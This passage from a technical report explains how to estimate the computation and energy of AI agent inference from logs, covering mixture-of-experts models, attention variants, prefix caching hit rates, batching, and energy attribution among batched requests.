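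| Textbook layer, unmasked attention | 11.3 | 0.77 | 2.43 | 3.2 |
| 6 per parameter, masked attention | 48 | 3.28 | 1.22 | 4.5 |

The bottom two rows use the formulas of Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues and of the July estimator. The totals differ by a factor of four, even though the model's dimensions are all public. A FLOP count for agent activity should therefore be reported with its formula, because a reader can't tell from the number whether it includes attention or a backward pass.

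Decode accounts for 12.5 TFLOP (trillion FLOPs) of the 2.2 PFLOP, or 0.6%. The rest is prefill, and prefix caching removes nearly nine-tenths of the total.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward networks, called experts, but sends each token to only a few of them. The parameter rule therefore applies only to the active parameters, which are the ones used for a given token. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) shows that published dense models, which use all their weights for every token, take close to 2 FLOPs per parameter in the forward pass, while mixture-of-experts models take far fewer, counting all parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in its main model, of which 37 billion are active, so computation with the weights takes about 74 GFLOP per token. Using the total would give 1,342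 GFLOP, about 18 times as much.

Training counts can also be mistaken for inference counts here. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives about 250 GFLOP per token for DeepSeek-V3, 394 for a dense model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 for one with 405 billion. The last figure is about 6 FLOP per parameter, so these are probably training counts. An estimator who used 250 GFLOP for an inference token would overstate the computation involving the model's weights more than threefold.

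Experts reduce the computation from the weights but not from attention, so the attention term matters even more for agents. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and a hidden size of 7,168. At 68,000 tokens of context, the general rule gives 119 GFLOP of attention per output token, already more than the 74 GFLOP from the weights. The true attention figure is more than twice as high, because the rule assumes that the lengths of all the heads add up to the hidden size, and in DeepSeek-V3 they add up to more than twice that.

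### Shared, compressed and sparse attention

Developers have changed attention in several ways to make long contexts cheaper, and most of these changes reduce memory traffic without reducing FLOPs.

Grouped-query attention, the most common of them, cuts the example model's KV cache to a quarter. Each of the 32 query heads is still compared with every earlier token, using keys it shares with three other heads, so the attention term remains 4*dLC*. Grouped-query attention saves FLOPs only in the smaller weight matrices that produce the keys and values. For the example model, the saving is 2 × 2*d*² × (1 − 1/4) = 3*d*² per layer, or 1.6 GFLOP per token.

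DeepSeek's models store one short compressed list per token instead of the full keys and values. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that DeepSeek-V3's cache takes up about 70 kilobytes per token of context. The example model's cache takes up 131 kilobytes per token, though the model has only about one-eightieth as many parameters. But the chip must recover the full keys and values from the compressed list before it can use them, as Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues explain. That takes extra arithmetic, so an inspector can't infer from a small cache that attention takes few FLOPs.

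Sparse attention reduces the attention operations per token. In a sparse layer, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens, for instance the most recent few thousand, and *C* in the formula becomes the number it attends to. If every second layer of the example model looked back only 4,096 tokens, attention would take 19 GFLOP per output token instead of 36. The estimate therefore also depends on the model's attention pattern, especially for the long contexts that agents produce.

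Low-precision arithmetic makes each number smaller but doesn't change the FLOP count. EleutherAI gives 4 bytes per parameter for 32-bit numbers, 2 for 16-bit numbers and 1 for 8-bit integers, so the weights of the example model shrink from 16 gigabytes to 8 when the operator converts them to 8 bits. The chip still does two operations per weight. Integer operations aren't strictly floating-point operations, so an agreement that sets limits in FLOP would have to define how to count them. Many serving programs convert compressed weights back to 16-bit numbers just before multiplying, in which case only the memory traffic changes.

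### When the architecture is secret

A commercial model's FLOP count depends mainly on the number of active parameters, the combined width of the attention heads over all layers (*d* × *L* in the example model) and, if some layers use sparse attention, how far back it reaches. Everything else, including the other dimensions that the developer keeps secret, changes the result by a few percent.

If the model is dense and its size is known, the inspector can guess the rest fairly well from published models. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues and *From Tokens to Watt-hours* together list eight dense models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their values of *d* × *L* run from about 100,000 to 164,000, or 27 to 45 GFLOP of attention per output token at 68,000 tokens of context. Adding about 15 GFLOP for the weights would bring the total to between 42 and 60 GFLOP, a range of about 18% either side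 of 51.

A model's total parameter count is a much weaker guide to its operations per token when the model may be a mixture of experts. By the same formula, Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model, needs more than six times as many attention operations per token as GPT-OSS 120B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, although GPT-OSS 120B has more parameters.

If the model's size is also unknown, the server's memory sets an upper limit on it. EleutherAI's rule of thumb allows up to 20% of overhead on top of the weights, so a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has room for about 533 billion parameters at 1 byte each or 267 billion at 2 bytes. A dense model that filled the server at 1 byte per parameter would take about 1,070 GFLOP per token for the weights. A 2-byte model that filled it and had the same share of active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 would take about 30 GFLOP. The two estimates differ by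 a factor of 36, and the real model might be smaller than the server allows.

The speed at which a model writes is another clue to its size. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that the speed at which operators can serve a dense model falls roughly with the square root of its parameter count, so a model with four times the parameters writes about half as fast. Inferring size from speed magnifies any error, because the inferred size depends on the square of the speed. Epoch AI also finds that speculative decoding can double a large model's speed at no extra cost, and an inspector who didn't know the operator used it would then put the model at a quarter of its true size. The relationship also describes how fast operators can serve a model, but many choose to run more slowly and serve more requests at once. Epoch AI recommends these scaling laws only for rough order-of-magnitude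 comparisons.

Outside evidence therefore can't determine a secret model's FLOP count to better than about a factor of ten, and perhaps not even that closely. If developers confidentially disclosed the few quantities the formula needs, the error would fall to perhaps 10%. They might accept this more readily than disclosing the full design, although many of them also keep the number of active parameters secret.

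### FLOPs, time and energy

Even an exact FLOP count doesn't determine how long the work takes or how much electricity it uses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of FlashAttention, the original version of the method described above. It does the same number of FLOPs as ordinary attention but moves 10 to 50 times less data to and from the GPU's main memory and runs 2 to 4 times faster.

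Epoch AI divides the time for a pass through a model into arithmetic, memory reads and writes, data transfer between GPUs, and fixed delays. It finds that both memory bandwidth and delays between GPUs limit the speed of fast decoding. In the example model, the attention step does only about 4 FLOPs during decode for each byte read from the KV cache. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, an Nvidia A100 can do about 156 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte, so reading the cache takes much longer than the arithmetic.

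An Nvidia H100 can do about 1 PFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at full speed it could finish the arithmetic for the example's 247 output tokens in about 13 milliseconds. If the request has the chip to itself, the chip must also read 25 gigabytes from memory for each token, or 6.2 terabytes in all. Epoch AI gives the H100's memory speed as 3.3 terabytes per second, so the reading takes 1.9 seconds, about 150 times as long as the arithmetic, and the chip draws power throughout.

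## Repeated context and prefix caching

Because agent software resends the transcript with every call, a log counts the same text many times. Take a session of 50 turns, where a turn is one model call and the tool results that follow it, and let every turn add 2,000 tokens. Together the 50 calls have

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 50 × 51 / 2 = 2,550,000 input tokens,

although the session contains only 100,000 tokens of distinct text. For *T* turns that each add *a* tokens, the total is *aT*(*T* + 1)/2, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the logged input. The model's own writing adds to the growth because, as *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) points out, output tokens become input tokens on the next turn.

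If the server started every call from scratch, attention would make the computation grow even faster. On Llama 3.1 8B, prefill for the 50 calls would take about 81 PFLOP, compared with 4 PFLOP if each token were prefilled only once.

Real sessions grow at about this rate, at least at first. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 121 million model calls from four Microsoft 365 applications in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*. One of the applications is a deep-research agent, which answers a request through a long series of model calls and searches. Its median input rose from 9,764 tokens on the first call to 68,118 on the thirtieth, an increase of about 2,000 per call. But in 90.9% of its sessions with more than one call, the input shrank at least once from one call to the next, and the median cut left 23.7% of the earlier context. The data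 don't show the cause, which could be summarizing, truncation or a switch to a model with a different role.

Such cuts end the quadratic growth. Suppose the agent software cuts the transcript to a quarter of its length whenever it reaches 130,000 tokens. A session of 200 turns would then log about 15 million input tokens instead of 40 million, and after the first cut the total would grow roughly linearly with the number of turns.

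Failures increase the total. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied GitHub Copilot's coding agent using 760 million model calls from one week in June 2026. The running example uses the paper's median token counts. After 9% of user messages, the agent fell into loops of failed commands and retries. These loops typically took 36 calls with more than 80,000 input tokens each, so a single message could add about 2.9 million input tokens to the log.

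### How a server finds repeated text

A token's keys and values depend on every token before it, so a server can reuse them only if all the preceding text is identical. vLLM checks this as follows:

1. It divides the input into blocks of equal length, by default 16 tokens.
2. It gives each block a hash, a short code calculated from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. Two blocks then have the same hash only if all the text up to that point is the same, apart from extremely rare coincidences.
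3. Starting with the first block, it looks up each hash among the blocks it has stored and stops at the first one it can't find.
4. It prefills everything after that point and stores the new blocks for the next call.

Rounding to whole blocks loses at most 15 tokens per call, which is negligible for an agent.

The server can keep the stored blocks in GPU memory or main memory, and they take up a lot of room in either. Chang and colleagues found that the KV cache of one Claude Code session on DeepSeek-V4 can reach 11 gigabytes. Arya and colleagues couldn't disclose the dimensions of Microsoft's production models, so they used those of Llama 2 70B to calculate cache sizes. On that assumption, the largest 1% of deep-research sessions would each need at least 88 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100. Keeping every session's cache from its first call to its last would take 502 terabytes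 of GPU memory at the peak, although the models would be working for only 5.6% of that time.

Operators therefore discard caches, either after a period without use or when memory runs short. Copilot's data suggest a time limit. When a user replied within two minutes, the median hit rate (the share of the input that came from the cache) was at least 95%. It fell to about 70% for gaps of 2 to 10 minutes and to 0–5% for longer gaps.

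The same agent work could cause very different amounts of prefill on two servers, depending on their cache limits. Arya and colleagues replayed the deep-research calls in a simulation. Discarding caches after an idle hour cut peak memory from 502 to 141 terabytes and raised the share of calls that had to recompute their context only from 4.07% to 4.53%. A one-minute limit raised that share to 14.1%. When they replayed the busiest hour with a tenth of the memory it needed, discarding the least recently used caches first, 63% of calls had to recompute their context.

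### What breaks a match

A change near the start of the input prevents the server from reusing the cache for anything after it. Tool descriptions usually come early, so adding a tool mid-session requires much more computation. If the change fell 2,000 tokens into the running example's input, the server could reuse only those 2,000 tokens and would have to prefill 66,000 instead of 5,000. Editing an early message or putting the current time in the standing instructions has the same effect. Some software removes the model's earlier reasoning from the transcript, but that usually adds little computation, because the text before the removed passage still matches.

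Summarizing a long history rewrites nearly all of it. Copilot's software did this in 7.8% of sessions, which accounted for 44.2% of all tokens. The median summary removed 72.8% of the input, and in 34.3% of cases the cache hit rate on the next call fell by 90% or more. If a context of 100,000 tokens shrinks to 27,200 and none of them match the cache, prefilling the new version on Llama 3.1 8B takes about 0.57 PFLOP, but the chip then reads 3.6 gigabytes of cache per output token instead of 13.1. Writing the summary also takes an extra model call, which took about 22% of the time the agent spent on the user's message.

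Changing models has a similar effect, since one model can't use another's keys and values. Copilot's average hit rate was 8% after a switch of models, compared with 55% when the user sent a new message without a switch. Most switches were reactions to errors or rate limits.

An unchanged request can miss the cache if it goes to different machines. Large services run copies of a model on many groups of machines, and each group may have only the caches it built itself. Arya and colleagues call such a group a deployment. In the deep-research traffic, the average hit rate was 88.9% when a call went to the same deployment as the previous one, 29.0% when it went to another in the same region and 23.5% when it went to another region. Microsoft's enterprise assistant, which uses a single model, showed the same pattern, with hit rates of 64.8%, 27.7% and 7.5%. However, only 2.9% of the deep-research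 calls moved to another deployment or region. If those calls were of average length, they would account for about a tenth of the input that the servers had to prefill.

### Published hit rates

Caching works best when software only adds text to the end of its context. Chang and colleagues measured hit rates of up to 99% for Claude Code, which does this, and of 1% or less for a deep-research application that rearranges its context or fetches new material at every step. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) found that 99.3% of 15.3 billion input tokens came from the cache when an enterprise used Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus model. The rate was 86.4% with a GLM model on the enterprise's own vLLM servers. *TokTier* (2026), a paper on preparing text for agent servers, cites 94.2% for a public set of Codex runs on programming tasks. For Copilot, Liu and colleagues report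 an average of 582,500 input tokens per user message, of which 545,300 were cached, which implies a rate of 93.6%.

| Workload | Source | Input tokens read from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus | *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* | 99.3% |
| Codex on programming tasks | *TokTier* | 94.2% |
| GitHub Copilot coding agent | Liu and colleagues | 93.6% |
| Coding with GLM on own servers | *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* | 86.4% |
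| Microsoft deep research | Arya and colleagues | 80.3% |
| Microsoft enterprise assistant | Arya and colleagues | 50.6% |
| Microsoft coding agent | Arya and colleagues | 49.6% |
| Microsoft enterprise chat | Arya and colleagues | 27.0% |

An application's label is a poor predictor of its cache hit rate. Two deep-research agents had hit rates of 80% and 1%, and the coding agents ranged from 50% to 99%. The 49.6% for Microsoft's coding agent is the least certain figure, because it comes from session totals in a different format from the others. If those totals counted cached tokens twice, once as input and again as cache reads, a true rate of 98% would appear as 49.5%. That may not have happened, but a rate near 50% for a coding agent is a reason to check how the token counts are defined.

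Session length also limits the hit rate. If a session of *T* turns never loses its cache, every turn adds the same number of tokens, and nothing is available from earlier sessions, the hit rate is 1 − 2/(*T* + 1). That gives 96.1% for 50 turns, but only 87.5% for 15, the median number of calls in a Copilot session. Standing instructions can raise the rate, since many sessions share them. They made up about 14% of Copilot's input. The first call after a user message had a hit rate of about 45%, and the rate levelled off at 92% to 94% by the third call.

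### The running example with caching

The 5,000 new tokens in the example come at the end of the context, so each of them attends to all 63,000 cached tokens as well as the new ones before it. The average is 65,500. On Llama 3.1 8B, the computation is:

- weights: 5,000 tokens × 14.0 GFLOP = 0.07 PFLOP
- attention: 5,000 tokens × 524,288 FLOPs × 65,500 = 0.17 PFLOP
- decode, as before: 0.01 PFLOP

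The total is about 0.25 PFLOP, compared with 2.2 PFLOP without caching. This nearly ninefold difference depends on one log field, the number of cached input tokens.

Multiplying the uncached prefill computation by the share of new tokens, 7.4%, would give 0.16 PFLOP instead of 0.24. This estimate is too low because tokens at the end of a long context take more computation than the average token in it.

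Caching doesn't reduce the work of decode, because the chip still has to read the whole KV cache for every output token, about 2.2 terabytes in all. At an H100's full speed, caching would shorten prefill from about 2.2 seconds to 0.24, but the memory reads in decode would still take 1.9 seconds if the request has the chip to itself. The cached request would therefore take about half as long as the uncached one, although it uses only a ninth of the FLOPs. In the energy formula of Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, the KV cache likewise accounts for 86% of the cached request's energy.

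An estimator therefore needs both the cached token count and the total input count. Counting only the 5,000 new tokens as context during decode would give 17.6 GFLOP per output token instead of 50.7, and a cache of 0.66 gigabytes, about a thirteenth of its real size.

The computation that remains after caching depends on output length, and the Copilot data on this are weaker. The telemetry omits reasoning tokens. The weekly total of 39.3 billion output tokens also implies an average of 52 per call, but a median of 247 would require an average of at least 123. The median is more believable. *TraceLab* (2026), a separate study of coding-agent traffic, found medians of 252 output tokens for Claude and 184 for Codex.

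A server may move a session's cache to main memory while a tool runs. In the example, it must then bring 8.3 gigabytes back to the GPU before the next call. This takes 0.13 seconds over a link that carries 64 gigabytes per second, the nominal speed of an H100's connection to its host. Moving the cache is much faster than recomputing the 63,000 tokens, which would take about 1.9 seconds at full speed, but a FLOP count doesn't include the transfer. The log doesn't include it either, because usage counts normally report a cached token the same way wherever the server kept it.

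### Sensitivity to the hit rate

The number of new tokens is the input multiplied by one minus the hit rate, so a small change in a high hit rate makes a large difference to prefill. A fall from 98% to 90% multiplies the new tokens by five. The table applies different rates to the running example.

| Input read from the cache | New tokens | FLOPs for the whole request (PFLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68,000 | 2.17 |
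| 50% | 34,000 | 1.40 |
| 80% | 13,600 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 6,800 | 0.34 |
| 98% | 1,360 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 680 | 0.05 |

The last two rows differ by one percentage point in cache hit rate but by a factor of two in new tokens. Memory traffic during decode is the same in every row, so energy varies less than FLOPs.

The 98% and 90% rates both describe Copilot. The first is the median over calls and the second is the average. Neither weights calls by their length, as an estimate of total prefill must. The average user message has 582,500 input tokens, of which 11,650 would be new at a 98% rate and 58,250 at a 90% rate. The reported averages imply 37,200 new tokens. An estimator should therefore divide total cached tokens by total input tokens across all calls, or use the counts for each call.

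The median is a poor guide to total prefill because a few calls that miss the cache account for most of it. In the Claude traffic that *TraceLab* covers, 2,937 calls had fewer than 1,000 cached tokens and processed an average of 136,100 new tokens each, or 400 million in total. About 67,000 other calls, which had either 64,000 to 128,000 cached tokens or more than 256,000, processed an average of roughly 1,500 new tokens each, or 100 million in total.

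A single cache miss can nearly double the number of tokens a session has to prefill. Suppose the user in the 50-turn session goes to lunch before the last turn and the server discards the cache. The last call then has to prefill 98,000 tokens a second time, which raises the session's total prefilled tokens from 100,000 to 198,000, while the hit rate falls only from 96.1% to 92.2%.

If a log records input tokens but not cached tokens, the length of each call still limits how many tokens could have been new. The maximum is the whole input. The minimum is the increase in length since the previous call, unless the server had already cached the standing instructions for other sessions, in which case it could be lower. For the 50-turn session, the limits are 100,000 and 2.55 million tokens, a range of more than 25 to 1. Call times can narrow this range. On a server that behaves like Copilot's,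 a gap of less than two minutes probably means a cache hit, and a gap of more than ten minutes probably means a miss. If the log also keeps the text of every call, an estimator can compare consecutive inputs to find the first token that differs. The server can't have reused the previous call's cache from that token on.

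## Batching: why the same token can cost very different amounts of energy

When the running example's request has an H100 to itself, the chip reads about 25 gigabytes per output token, 16 of weights and 8.9 of KV cache. Operators reduce this traffic by batching requests. In each step (one pass through the model), all the requests in a batch share one read of the weights, but each still needs its own cache.

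With static batching, the server starts a group of requests together, and the batch shrinks as the shorter answers finish. Most current engines, including vLLM, use continuous batching, in which requests join and leave between steps, so a queued request can replace a finished one a few milliseconds later. A request that generates 247 tokens may therefore share its steps with dozens of different requests, and a single batch size logged for the whole call can only be an average.

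### What sharing the weights saves

Fortuna and colleagues turn this into a formula for decode:

energy per output token ≈ (weight bytes / batch size + KV-cache bytes) × energy per byte

The energy per byte is the chip's power divided by its memory speed. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and reads 3.3 terabytes per second, which gives about 0.21 joules per gigabyte. The table applies the first part of the formula to Llama 3.1 8B.

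| Batch size | Gigabytes read per output token, 1,000 tokens of context | Gigabytes read per output token, 68,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 | 24.9 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 11.2 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 9.2 |

A batch of 16 cuts the traffic about 14-fold for a short chat but only 2.5-fold for the coding agent. The agent's traffic can't fall below the 8.9 gigabytes of its own cache, however large the batch, so the reduction never exceeds 2.8-fold. Sixteen such requests would also need 159 gigabytes for weights and caches, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. It can fit seven, which cuts the traffic 2.2-fold.

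Measurements support the form of the formula. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of single steps on an H100 running a model with 7 billion parameters. With inputs of 512 tokens, a decode step used 2.66 joules for one request and 9.15 joules for 256, so the chip's energy per output token fell from 2.66 joules to 0.036, a factor of 74. For models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the energy shared by all requests in a step was between 0.17 and 0.21 joules per gigabyte of weights, close to the 0.21 calculated from the H100's ratings. The match is partly luck, because the chip drew only about 400 watts in a single-request step but also read the weights at about two-thirds of its rated speed, and these two errors largely cancel.

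Fortuna and colleagues tested the formula on an older chip, Nvidia's A100, with batches of 2 to 256 requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a chip energy per output token of 3.3 joules divided by the batch size, plus a floor of 0.06 joules. Their paper puts the gap between the 3.3 joules and the value calculated from the chip's ratings at less than 10% in one place and a factor of 2.7 in another. An A100 rated at 400 watts and 2 terabytes per second would need 3.2 joules to read 16 gigabytes, which supports the smaller gap. The formula gives a floor of 0.06 joules for a context of about 2,300 tokens but 1.8 joules for one of 68,000, so applying the fitted floor to a coding agent with the longer context would underestimate it by a factor of 30.

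### Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches

Requests in a mixture-of-experts model share fewer parameter reads because their tokens go to different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for one token, but a large batch can make the server read nearly all 671 billion.

In each of its mixture layers, DeepSeek-V3 sends a token to 8 of 256 experts. If the choices were random, a batch of *b* requests would use a share of 1 − (1 − 8/256)ᵇ of the experts, which is 3% for one request, 22% for 8 and 87% for 64. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, so the experts hold about 654 billion and the rest of the model about 17 billion. At one byte per parameter, the server reads 37 gigabytes of weights per output token for one request, 20 for a batch of 8, and 9 for a batch of 64. A batch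 of 64 therefore cuts the weights read per token by a factor of four, compared with a factor of 64 for a dense model. In practice, the choice of experts isn't random, and a batch of similar requests would share more experts and read fewer weights.

The StepSplit measurements show the same effect in joules. When Luo and colleagues increased the batch from one request per step to eight, the shared energy of a step rose by 4% for the dense 7-billion-parameter model but more than doubled, from 2.5 to 5.9 joules, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each request's share of that energy fell 7.7-fold in the dense model and 3.4-fold in the mixture-of-experts model. So when making an estimate for a commercial model that may be a mixture of experts, we can't simply divide the weight traffic by the batch size.

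### An agent with a server to itself

Luo and colleagues' agent measurements, published in September 2026, show how much batching affects a whole server's energy use. The server had two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, each with 96 gigabytes of memory and a 600-watt power limit, and vLLM split Qwen3.8-27B across them at 16-bit precision. The group read the GPU and CPU energy counters ten times a second and the server's own power sensors once a second.

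The agent worked through its 50 programming tasks alone, and the model solved the mathematics problems one at a time. In a separate test, the server used continuous batching to answer chat prompts that arrived at rates of 1 to 16 per second. The energy below is for the whole server, divided by output tokens only. The speed in the first row and the power in the second are calculated from the paper's other figures.

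| Workload | Server power (W) | Output tokens per second | Joules per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, one task at a time | 1,406 | 24 | 58.4 |
| Mathematics, one problem at a time | 1,430 | 48 | 29.8 |
| Chat, 1 request per second | 1,185 | 401 | 2.96 |
| Chat, 4 requests per second | 1,327 | 1,158 | 1.15 |
| Chat, 16 requests per second | 1,375 | 1,494 | 0.92 |

The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the saturated server, although server power differed by only 2% between the two. Within the chat runs, energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2 as the request rate rose from 1 to 16 per second, while power rose 16%. This understates the effect of batching because the server was already batching at the lowest rate. If no request ran faster than 48 tokens per second, the server needed at least eight simultaneous requests to produce 401 tokens per second.

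Luo and colleagues give three reasons for the 63-fold gap: the agent's calls had no other requests to share a batch with, its growing context made prefill longer, and the GPUs sat idle while tools ran. Idle time explains little of the gap, because the GPUs' average power was close to what they drew when busy. The readings imply that they were idle about 2% of the time, or 8% if they drew about 840 watts when active, as the mathematics runs suggest. Even at 8%, waiting for tools would have lengthened the runs by less than a tenth.

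The mathematics runs help separate the other two reasons, because they also had no batching but used short prompts and no tools. They used 32 times as much energy per output token as saturated chat, which leaves a factor of two between mathematics and the agent. Most of that factor probably comes from prefill and longer contexts. Energy per turn rose as the context grew, in step with the time per turn. The setup description doesn't mention prefix caching. If the server prefilled the whole transcript at every call, a level 3 log would show this directly.

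The factor of 32 is uncertain. The paper reports that up to about 20 requests ran in parallel at higher loads, but 20 requests at 48 tokens per second each would produce only 960 tokens per second, well short of 1,494. Either more requests ran at once, or the single-request runs were slower than the limit set by the server's memory, in which case some of their 29.8 joules had a cause other than the lack of batching.

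An operator who batched the same agents wouldn't cut energy use by a factor of 63 either. The chat prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary conversations much shorter than an agent's transcripts, and batching helps less when contexts are long.

The operator's power settings also change the energy per token. In the mathematics runs, capping each GPU at 400 watts left the speed unchanged, as expected if memory was the limit. A 300-watt cap made the model 3.1 times slower and raised the server's energy per output token to 2.5 times its value at 400 watts. But for chat at 4 requests per second, the 300-watt cap gave the lowest energy per token of all the settings.

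### Estimating the batch size from call times

A level 3 log doesn't contain the batch size, but we can roughly estimate it from the call times. Suppose the log shows that Llama 3.1 8B wrote the running example's answer at 42 tokens per second, or one token every 24 milliseconds. An H100 can read about 78 gigabytes in that time. Subtracting 16 gigabytes for the weights leaves 62, enough for the caches of seven such requests.

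If the chip reached only 70% of its rated memory speed, a typical figure in the measurements that Fortuna and colleagues cite, it read 55 gigabytes per step and served four or five requests at once. The energy per output token would then be about 50% higher than with seven requests, because the chip produced fewer tokens in the same 24 milliseconds. The method also assumes that the other requests had similar contexts and that no long prefill slowed the steps. A log of every request on the server gives a better estimate, because the estimator can count the overlapping calls at each moment.

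### Dividing a batch's energy among its requests

No meter can show how much of a batch's energy belongs to one request, and physics doesn't determine it either, because the hardware has to read the weights whether one request needs them or ten. Any division of the shared energy is therefore a convention. The usual reference is the Shapley value from game theory, which is the energy a request adds when it joins the batch, averaged over every order in which the requests could join. Suppose request A would use 100 joules alone, request B 60 joules alone, and both together 120. If A joins first, it adds 100 joules and B adds 20. If B joins first, it adds 60 and A adds 60. The average is 80 joules for A and 40 for B, which add up to the batch's 120.

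Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, measured Shapley values with a system called JouleShare. They took groups of eight requests, ran all 255 possible subsets of each group on a GPU, and repeated this for 80 groups, four models and two kinds of batching. Eight requests served together in a static batch used an average of 1,989 joules of GPU energy, versus 8,532 when served one after another. The researchers then compared the Shapley values with the simplest rule, which divides energy in proportion to tokens. That rule assigned roughly a quarter of each batch's energy to the wrong requests. In the worst case, it assigned 2,528 joules to a request whose Shapley value was 975 joules, because the request had 8,254 input tokens and input tokens use much less energy than output tokens.

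Exact Shapley values need a separate run for every subset, which is hopeless for a batch of 32, with more than 4 billion subsets. StepSplit avoids the runs by treating the energy of each step as one shared part plus a part for each request. The Shapley value then becomes

a request's energy = its own part + the sum, over its steps, of (shared part / requests in that step).

The server's record of which requests took part in each step is enough to calculate this. For static batches of 8 to 256 requests, the results differed from measured Shapley values by 0.4% to 4.3%, compared with 13% to 61% for the token rule.

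A request's fair share of a batch's energy depends on the other requests in the batch. When Luo and colleagues served 32 chat requests in a batch of 256 instead of a batch of 32, the requests' shares fell to between 29% and 86% of their earlier size, and the shares of requests with long outputs fell the most. The share also depends on whether the analyst counts idle power. JouleShare subtracts it before dividing the energy, while StepSplit includes it, and it accounted for 24% to 46% of the energy that StepSplit divided.

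An inspector can mostly avoid the question by comparing totals. Under any of these rules, the shares add up to the measured energy of the batch, so errors in the individual shares cancel out. Total energy is also easier to predict. On a laboratory server, with a full record of every step that took place, the StepSplit model predicted the chip energy of random subsets of 128 requests with an average error of 0.2% to 0.7%. Few agent logs would include such a record.

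Attribution also matters when only some of a server's requests appear in the log. Suppose seven requests share an H100 running Llama 3.1 8B, and three of them are unlogged. If each request has 1,000 tokens of context, the unlogged three raise the memory traffic of a decode step by about 2%. At 68,000 tokens each, they raise it by 52%. Short unlogged requests can therefore run in the same batches as logged ones while adding almost no energy to decode, and a power meter would barely detect them.

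### FLOP utilization

FLOP utilization is the FLOPs a workload needs divided by the FLOPs the chips could have done in the same time. When the running example's request has the chip to itself, utilization during decode is about 0.7%, because the chip takes 1.9 seconds to read the data from memory and only 13 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Seven such requests batched together reach 1.5%, and no batch size could raise utilization above about 2%.

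A working service does better. In early 2025 DeepSeek published figures for the system behind its V3 and R1 models, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. Over 24 hours at the end of February, the service received 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion came from the cache, and wrote 168 billion output tokens. It used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800 GPUs. The utilization follows in three steps:

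1. The service processed 266 billion new input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. At 74 GFLOP each, the weights took 3.2 × 10²² FLOP.
2. The average output token had a context of 4,989 tokens, for which attention takes about 25 GFLOP with DeepSeek's wide attention heads. If input tokens took as much, which is probably too high, attention took another 1.1 × 10²² FLOP.
3. The 1,814 GPUs supplied 157 million GPU-seconds. An H800 is an export version of the H100 with the same peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, about 2 PFLOP per second for 8-bit numbers and 1 PFLOP per second for 16-bit. DeepSeek multiplies by the weights in 8 bits and does the central part of attention in 16.

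The weights therefore used about 10% of the available capacity and attention at most another 7%. The extra arithmetic for DeepSeek's compressed cache could add several percentage points. An inspector who counted the chips and assumed they ran at full speed would overstate the FLOPs by a factor of roughly six to ten. Measuring everything against the 16-bit peak would double the weights' share to 20%, so utilization figures should be reported with their number format.

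DeepSeek also gives average speeds per server of 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill, including cached tokens, and 14,800 output tokens per second in decode. Dividing the day's tokens by these speeds gives 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, which together match the published average of about 227. The speeds must therefore be averages over all the time that servers were assigned to the service, including quiet periods. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source copy of the system on 96 H100s that reached 22,300 output tokens per second per server, about 50% more. Its test used 2,000-token inputs, and these shorter contexts probably explain part of the difference. Steadier load probably explains another part.

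### Speed targets

A larger batch makes each step longer, so every user in it waits longer for the next token. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens per second. At that speed, a decode server producing 14,800 tokens per second was handling about 700 requests at once, or nearly 90 per GPU. A service that promised twice the speed would have to use smaller batches and more chip time per token.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* estimates the cost of serving R1 at three speeds per user. From the cheapest speed to the most expensive, the cost per million tokens rises from $0.81 to $8.57 on H200 chips and from $0.18 to $1.06 on Nvidia's newer GB300 system. These figures assume a fixed price per chip-hour, so chip time per token varies by a factor of about 11 on the H200 and 6 on the GB300. Energy per token probably varies almost as much, since power changes far less than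 throughput when the batch grows.

Spreading a model over more chips can also make it run faster. In the StepSplit tests by Luo and colleagues, splitting a model over two or four H100s made each step 1.4 to 2.2 times faster but used 18% to 40% more energy for the same work. A laboratory that wants its research agents to finish quickly may accept the extra energy use, whereas one that runs agents overnight in bulk has no reason to.

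### Separate machines for prefill and decode

A long prefill delays every other request in its step. On the H100 in the StepSplit tests, a step that included a 7,142-token prefill lasted 158 milliseconds, compared with 6.7 milliseconds for an ordinary decode step. One remedy is chunked prefill, which splits the input across several steps. Another is to run prefill and decode on separate machines, as DeepSeek does. Each of its prefill units has 4 servers, and each decode unit has 18. The larger decode unit lets each GPU hold only two or three experts and process many tokens with each.

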